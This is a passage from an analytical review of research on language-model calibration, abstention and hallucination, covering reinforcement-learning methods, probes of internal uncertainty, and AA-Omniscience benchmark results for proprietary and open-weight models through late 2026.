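Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and with RLCR. One experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so many questions lacked the necessary information. A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. They tested the HotpotQA models on similar questions and six other datasets, and the maths models on similar problems and five other datasets. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from the models' stated confidence.

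| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *Maths* | | | | |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

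MIT's article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, quotes Puri as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". The table supports this only outside the trained tasks, since RLVR lowered ECE on the trained tasks in both experiments.

After RLVR, the model's HotpotQA results are what we would expect if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. With 63.0% accuracy, that would give the reported ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, because it can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. Stated confidence therefore rose by at least about 7 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but grew on the other tasks, where accuracy rose by less than 1 point.

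It isn't clear why stated confidence rose, because the RLVR model didn't give a confidence figure during training and so couldn't have been rewarded for a high one. Training a model to commit to a single answer may raise the confidence it states later, but the experiment doesn't test this. The base model's stated confidence was also already close to the maximum, so ordinary RLVR can't account for most of the final model's overconfidence.

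RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy there by less than 1 point. It also made confidence more informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks, compared with 0.50 after RLVR. This improves on the reward-model repairs by Leng and colleagues, which mostly lowered confidence across all answers.

Damani and colleagues also instructed the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so they tested the effects of the reward and the instructions separately. Asking the RLVR model for this analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

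After RLCR, ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still above 0.20, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. In the maths experiment, a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR lowered ECE on other tasks further, to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's. All these results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters.

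### Questions that have no answer

A model can guess because it lacks a fact or because it fails to notice that a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for the second failure. Suppose a user writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The model can't calculate the dose without the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises and answers that nobody knows.

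Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training by comparing two open-weight reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models were s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5-32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. On average, they abstained 24% less than the original assistants. They also abstained less in maths and science, where s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than its original model did.

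However, both models learned to reason by imitating worked examples from other models, so this isn't direct evidence about right-or-wrong rewards. They may have picked up the habit of always reaching an answer from those examples rather than from being rewarded for guesses.

The Tülu 3 results are more relevant because they compare checkpoints from before and after RLVR. SFT and DPO mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions, except where the context lacked necessary information. RLVR, which rewards checkable answers, then partly reversed that increase. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this. If a human taste for confident answers were the main cause of guessing, we would expect abstention to fall during DPO, the preference-training stage.

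Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, while abstention stayed the same or fell. The pattern was similar for the Llama-based model but mixed for OpenAI's o1. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, so at least some of the failures come from default behaviour that an operator can change. The measurements depend on a small language model that judged whether each reply abstained, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people.

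Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one maths test before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training, though most had rarely declined before it.

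Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a point. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares models trained with and without the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
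|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The change worked for three of the four models. The smallest one needed a share of 30% or more before it reliably declined to answer. Accuracy fell slightly on most tests, and by up to 10 points on AMC 2023, though that test has only 40 problems.

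Song and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. They didn't test how often the models declined factual questions that do have answers, so a refusal rate of 99% on unanswerable ones could partly reflect a habit of declining anything that isn't maths. The new reward also gave no credit for declining a hard but solvable problem, so guessing was still the better strategy on those. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the unanswerable problems written by a language model were faulty, so some of the training may have taught models to decline solvable problems.

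The scoring may also exaggerate the original drop, because only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer counted as a refusal. A model that wrote "not enough information" would have counted as hallucinating.

### When reasoning improves calibration

Other research finds that reasoning makes models better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary assistants do, and become better calibrated as they reason. Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, was much better calibrated when it used extended reasoning.

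This seems to contradict the results for RLVR, but the paper also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on reasoning training. Ordinary assistants also became better calibrated when the researchers gave them three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to follow. Thinking for longer before stating a confidence can therefore help, even if the training that teaches a model to think makes it more overconfident. Damani and colleagues found signs of both effects. RLVR raised ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46, and asking the trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered it to 0.39.

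The result also depends on which form of confidence is measured. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLVR made stated confidence scores less overconfident but token probabilities more so. Calibration studies mostly use questions that have answers. A model could be well calibrated on those questions and still fail to detect that a dose can't be calculated without the patient's weight.

Most of this evidence counts against the idea that training makes models sound confident instead of making them competent. In Damani and colleagues' maths experiment, RLVR raised accuracy on other tasks by nearly 5 points but worsened calibration on them. RLVR similarly led Tülu 3 8B to give more trivia answers with near certainty, and about three of the added answers were right for every one that was wrong.

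These results therefore give some support to the first part of the critics' claim, that training raises confidence relative to accuracy, mainly on questions unlike those in training. The second part, that training rewards the display of confidence itself, can't explain these cases, because the reward ignored wording and stated confidence. The reward did favor answering over declining, but it also favored correct answers. RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy to within 1 point on both trained tasks, which suggests that developers don't have to accept overconfidence to get that accuracy.

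## Whether a model registers doubt that it does not express

RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, can only work if something inside the model differs between its right and wrong answers. If an assistant has such a signal but sounds sure of every answer, its training has changed how it expresses confidence, and developers could correct that without adding any knowledge. More careful wording wouldn't help anyone find the errors of an assistant that lacks the signal, because it has no doubt to express.

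"Doubt" here means only a measurable quantity that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers look for it by asking the model to judge its own answer, comparing repeated answers to the same question, or reading its internal activations.

### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models. After a model answered a question, the researchers put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "True", which they call P(True).

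With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the model's answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

A brief test on an assistant trained with RLHF bears more directly on the critics' claim. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions looked badly calibrated, but adjusting a single setting, called temperature, largely fixed them on three different tests. With two options, a temperature of *T* changes odds of *r* to *r*^(1/*T*), so at the researchers' value of 2.5, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, and 95% becomes 76%. This keeps the options in the same order and can't add information that the model lacks. The assistant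 must therefore still have had much of the information it needed to tell doubtful answers from reliable ones, and RLHF had mainly made its probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured P(True) separately for each of the four options in MMLU questions. It prompted each assistant both in plain text, like a base model, and in the usual chat format. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 25% would get a Brier score of 0.188 (lower is better) without knowing anything.

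| Model | Base | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.565 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.317 |

In plain text, the Llama 70B assistant judged answers almost as well as its base model, so post-training left nearly all of the signal intact. In the chat format, its score was barely better than a constant guess, though some of that may be due to overly extreme probabilities that a temperature adjustment could correct. Gemma 3 4B's base model, by contrast, did no better than a constant guess, despite an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.021. Its chat version came close to the 0.75 that a model would get for calling every option certainly true. Post-training made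 Gemma far more overconfident, but by this measure the base model had hardly any signal to suppress.

### The same answer from the model and from the user

The chat format marks who wrote each message, and this affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six assistants a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's own message or the user's. They then asked for confidence through P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the lowest and highest average difference in confidence between the two placements across the three methods. The last row is for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study.

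| Test | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.1 to 19.5 points | 0.080 to 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.0 to 10.9 points | 0.063 to 0.080 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 to 19.6 points | 0.063 to 0.181 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 to 26.8 points | 0.098 to 0.261 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 to 22.2 points | 0.077 to 0.113 |

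The model knows the same facts in both conditions, so this part of its overconfidence can't come from ignorance. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own output, as if it would have written something else had it been unsure. But in the multiple-choice test, they put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to produce the effect.

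Attributing answers to the user reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it. When only one of four options can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The fall in expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple choice is weak evidence of hidden doubt, because three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. Better evidence comes from a group of wrong answers to which the models assigned near-zero confidence when the answers were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. The models could express appropriate doubt about these answers, and the change in framing removed it. For other answers, confidence in right and wrong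 ones overlapped heavily.

### Comparing repeated answers

A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how many answers agree. If 14 of 20 agree, the model's confidence by this measure is 70%. The method works on proprietary services that don't provide token probabilities, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

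Models repeat the same wrong answer across samples often enough to matter. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 TriviaQA questions and sampled three additional answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three additional answers matched the wrong one. The same happened with two of the other model's eight errors.

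Asking these models for their confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than measuring agreement between samples did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and three extra samples are a crude measure of agreement. Still, both models expressed doubt in mostly the right places when asked, which suggests that where ordinary answers omit doubt, the problem is in expressing it. Stated confidence was not fully stable, as equivalent wordings of the request moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

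### Reading the internal activations

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They record the activations **h** for many questions, note which questions the model answers correctly, and fit a list of weights **v** so that σ(**v** · **h**) estimates the probability that an answer is correct. This requires access to the model's parameters, which only the developer has for proprietary models.

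Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict before answering what share would be correct. On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.864. Without further training it was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on programming and 0.624 on GSM8K maths problems. Adding tasks other than GSM8K to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. Calibration transferred less well, and the predictions were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks.

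A predictor like this might learn which questions are hard for any model, which would be little evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers checked by comparing two similarly capable models with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports a more skeptical view, that language models have no real metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and only reproduce patterns from their training data. Whether or not that view is right, developers could use a signal that picks out errors.

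A probe can find information that plays no part in what the model writes. Researchers test whether the information affects the output by changing the activations and observing what the model writes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse to answer, so recognition helps determine whether it answers.

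*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, Claude declines to answer by default because a "can't answer" circuit stays active until something, such as a familiar name, switches it off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that this goes wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, because the name still switches off the circuit.

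Suppose someone asks which primary school a famous footballer attended. The familiar name turns off the circuit that makes the model decline by default, so the model gives a plausible school. It would have declined to answer about an unknown player. The error comes from a signal that tracks familiarity with the person instead of knowledge of the school, so the model isn't necessarily hiding doubt about its answer. The finding also complicates the critics' account, because this assistant had a strong default towards declining. But it concerns one older model, and other developers' assistants may work differently.

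### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

If the existing signal is poor, developers could train a better one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with 10 open-weight models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, then examined what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. For each question, they measured accuracy as the probability that the original model assigned to the right option. They trained a probe and a small set of added parameters to predict this probability before any answer, and tested them on different topics.

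Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

The researchers then compared the learned confidence with the consistency of the answers:

Consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

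Here *M* is the number of options and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it's wrong.

On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although accuracy on many questions did. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

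Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the learned confidence tracked consistency. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking survived but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

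Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning. Near the training data, a model learns its own track record, much as an outside observer could. Elsewhere, it relies on how concentrated its answers are. This is often a good guide because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent, but it cannot distinguish a false belief from a true one that the model holds just as firmly.

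This limits any repair that relies on internal signals alone. If 100 answers each had a consistency of 95% and 85 were right, assigning each a confidence of 85% would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the 15 errors from the right answers. Finding the errors would take outside information, such as a document search or training on similar questions with known answers. RLCR's results are consistent with this, since the method calibrated the model much better on the trained tasks than on others.

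The researchers say only that consistent errors may be undetectable from inside the model, and their experiment doesn't prove it. The models were small, and reasoning might have exposed a conflict with something else the model had learned. In Meyer and colleagues' results, stated confidence was a much better guide to errors than agreement among samples, so some models may have information about their errors that agreement doesn't reveal.

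### Matching the wording to the internal signal

Where a useful signal does exist, the assistant still has to put it into words. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for this:

Faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

A language model estimates each statement's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the statement. If that share is 70%, a flat assertion scores 0.7 and a "probably" that readers take to mean 70% scores 1. The researchers then give equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 however often its answers agree.

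In tests on factual questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models never hedged without special instructions, though their repeated answers often disagreed. Their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and gave inconsistent answers without hedging.

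Better instructions make a model's wording somewhat more faithful to its confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write system prompts that tell an assistant to reflect on its confidence and convey it in words. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. The study also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. The two goals conflict when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because a hedge would fit its low accuracy but not the agreement among its samples.

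A later method changes the model itself. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward, which also covers correctness, is higher when these scores match the agreement among sampled answers. The model also predicts how well its scores will match, and training gives extra weight to good replies for which this prediction is accurate:

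Weight = 1 + *Z*, where *Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

Another language model then turns the scores into hedges. The researchers call the training step RLMF. They trained the models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on ten datasets. They scored the results with a revised faithfulness measure that also runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
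| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| with MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| with RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| with MetaFaith prompt | 0.63 | 51% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| with RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |

The RLMF figures are for the numerical scores, and turning those scores into words changed faithfulness by at most 0.02. Even with MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Both were much more accurate than the small models, so a more competent model doesn't necessarily express its doubt more faithfully. The small models' improvement is good evidence that training can change how a model expresses doubt without making it less accurate.

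Faithful wording can still mislead, because faithfulness measures whether the wording matches the agreement among a model's samples, not whether the answer is true. If a model wrongly names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital in all 20 samples, "It's Dar es Salaam" gets a perfect faithfulness score. In the Llama results, the wording matched the model's internal confidence more closely after RLMF than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but that confidence was a worse guide to whether the answer was right. The Brier score comparing agreement among samples with accuracy, where lower is better, was 0.26 after RLMF and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

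## Results across open-weight and proprietary models

Outsiders can't read a proprietary model's activations and often can't get its token probabilities. But they can ask any model the same questions and count how often it answers wrongly instead of declining. AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues whose scoring formulas appeared earlier, does this for both open-weight and proprietary models.

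### How the test works

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and science. Jackson and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources and filter out ambiguous or easy ones. For example, the right answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong. If the model replies that it can't be certain without a reliable source, the question counts as not attempted.

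The models have no search tools or documents. They are prompted to give only the answer, or to say so if they don't know. The answer-only format removes most of the wording that could make an answer sound more or less sure, so the test measures displayed confidence only through the choice to answer, and it makes declining easy.

It gives three main scores: accuracy, the hallucination rate, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones). Any two of them determine the third. If *a* is accuracy, *h* is the hallucination rate and *s* is the net score, all as fractions, then:

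*s* = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*s* + *h*)/(1 + *h*) and *h* = (*a* − *s*)/(1 − *a*)

Values with an asterisk below come from these formulas and may be off by a few points because of rounding. From the same scores, we can calculate how often a model was right when it gave an answer, which is *a*/(*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)) if we leave out partly right answers. This figure matters most to a user who sees only an answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

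### The baseline in November 2025

When the test came out, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Here are four of the proprietary ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 54% |
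| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models because it declined most of the questions. But its answers were right no more often than those of GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Haiku's knowledge was so limited that most of the answers it gave were wrong. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean users can trust the answers a model gives.

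The open-weight models also varied in how readily they guessed. Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the lowest in the test. Its net score was better than those of versions of Kimi K2, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Haiku but guessed much more often.

### April 2026

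By April 2026, the leading models were considerably more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The table compares it with two proprietary rivals and two open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) confirms that both open-weight models were out by the end of April.

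| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proprietary* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 33 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46%* | 36% | 26 | 70% |
| *Open-weight* | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43%* | 94% | −10 | 45% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 39% | 6 | 56% |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question whether or not it knew the answer, which is the behaviour critics complain about. But it is weak evidence of confidence taking the place of competence, because it gave 18 more right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5 did five months earlier, and about 12 fewer wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was still 5 points higher, because the number of questions it couldn't answer correctly fell proportionally more than the number of wrong answers.

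The two open-weight models scored below Claude Opus 4.7 for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 declined to answer almost as readily as Opus but was less accurate. If it had matched Opus's accuracy and kept its own hallucination rate, its net score would have been about 25 instead of 6, close to Opus's 26. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly as accurate as Opus but rarely declined to answer. With its own accuracy and Opus's hallucination rate, it would have scored about 23 instead of −10.

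Across these five models, the proprietary and open-weight groups differed more clearly in accuracy than in willingness to decline. The proprietary models averaged 53% accuracy and the open-weight ones 38%, a gap of 15 points, while accuracy within each group varied by only 10 or 11 points. Average hallucination rates for the two groups were about 9 points apart, but the rates varied by 50 points among the proprietary models and 55 among the open-weight ones, so knowing that a model was open-weight would have been very little help in predicting whether it would guess.

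Five leading models can't represent all the others, and the comparison also depends on when each model was tested. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 46% accurate, about the same as Opus 4.7 had been three months earlier. So at least part of the knowledge gap may be a lag of a few months.

Kimi K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6, which Artificial Analysis describes as a step back. However, in every 100 questions, K3 gave 13 more right answers than K2.6 (46 compared with 33) and one or two more wrong ones (about 28 compared with 26).

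K3 also shows that a model's classification can depend on the date. When it was tested, K3 was not yet an open-weight model in the sense used here, because nobody outside Moonshot could download it. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Moonshot planned to release the parameters on 27 July, ten days after Artificial Analysis published these results.

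### More caution with the same knowledge

Some successive models from the same developer differ mainly in how often they decline to answer. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, which implies a hallucination rate of about 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 33. When they did answer, the older model was right 58% of the time and the newer one 71%.

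Open-weight developers have made similar changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash had a hallucination rate of 96% in April. An updated version in July gained 7 points on the net score, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes entirely to fewer hallucinations. If accuracy didn't change, the hallucination rate was still about 85%. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also improved on its predecessor by declining to answer more often (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

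These cases make it hard to argue that a model guesses only because it lacks knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered no more questions correctly than its predecessor, but it guessed much less. It is unclear which change in training was responsible, since the developers may have changed many things between versions.

### The newest results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored 2 points lower on average than on the previous version, with a median drop of 0.6. Some scores changed much more, so results from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

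The table shows Artificial Analysis's results for four leading proprietary models. Where the published rankings give only a limit, the table lists the highest possible value.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most 53%* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48%* | 4% | at most 46 |

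Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, while Carbon answers about 59 correctly and 5 incorrectly and mostly declines the rest. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

Argon gives even fewer wrong answers, only two to four per 100 questions. It gets fewer questions right than Fable, but it scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' overall index of capabilities, where the leader scored 58. A highly capable model can therefore decline most of what it doesn't know. In November 2025, by contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku.

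Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had a net score of 6 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*. That is 48 points behind Carbon, but the net score alone doesn't show why. A model with 34% accuracy and a 42% hallucination rate would score 6, and so would one with 20% accuracy and a 17.5% hallucination rate.

On the older version, GLM-5.3 had a net score of 14, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)*, the Japanese edition of the same comparison, and an accuracy of 34%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 30%, lower than that of Opus 4.7. Like Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.3 apparently trailed because it had less factual knowledge.

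DeepSeek's models have continued to do badly on net score. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* compares an open-weight and a proprietary model that were almost level on the overall index in September, at 40 and 39. But on the older version of AA-Omniscience, which measures factual reliability, the DeepSeek model scored −5 and Grok scored 25.

The gap between the groups also depends on which models count as open. On its overall index, Artificial Analysis puts the best "open weights" model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader. But Moonshot hadn't yet released that model's parameters, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind. The index covers coding, science and office work as well as facts, so neither gap measures overconfidence.

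### Model size and reasoning effort

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate. The proprietary models' higher accuracy may therefore come from their size rather than from their weights being private. This is hard to check because their developers rarely publish parameter counts, though Elon Musk gave a figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4, which shared the highest accuracy in November 2025. Larger open-weight models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates, and two fairly small Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than others of similar or larger size.

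Very small models can also have the lowest hallucination rates. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%, as Jackson and colleagues reported on the test's results page. A model with about a billion parameters can't store many specialist facts, so it can only reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every time it doesn't know.

Many models have settings that control how much they reason before they answer. On the overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. Factual recall seems to depend less on this setting, at least near the top of the range. GPT-5.5 was 57% accurate at its highest setting and 56% at the next one down, and Fable 5.1 was 68% and 67% accurate. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly better net score at "high" (44) than at "xhigh" (43). Differences this small can't explain a 50-point gap between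 two models' hallucination rates, though switching reasoning off might have a larger effect.

One result for a reasoning model looks wrong. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus with reasoning, but it had listed 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus when the test launched. A model that never answers wrongly has a net score equal to its accuracy. The third-highest net score in March was 14, so this model's accuracy can't have been above about 14%, compared with 36% at launch. Either the model declined to answer almost every question or something went wrong with the run.

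The entries for Fable 5.1 are labelled "Default Fallback", and those for its predecessor name Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A second model may therefore have produced some of the answers. If so, the scores are a fair test of what customers get, but they are harder to use as evidence about how one model was trained.

### Prompts and search tools

The high hallucination rates are more striking because the models guessed even though the test told them to admit ignorance. Low rates such as Argon's may not carry over to ordinary use, where users rarely give such an instruction and a chat service may add its own.

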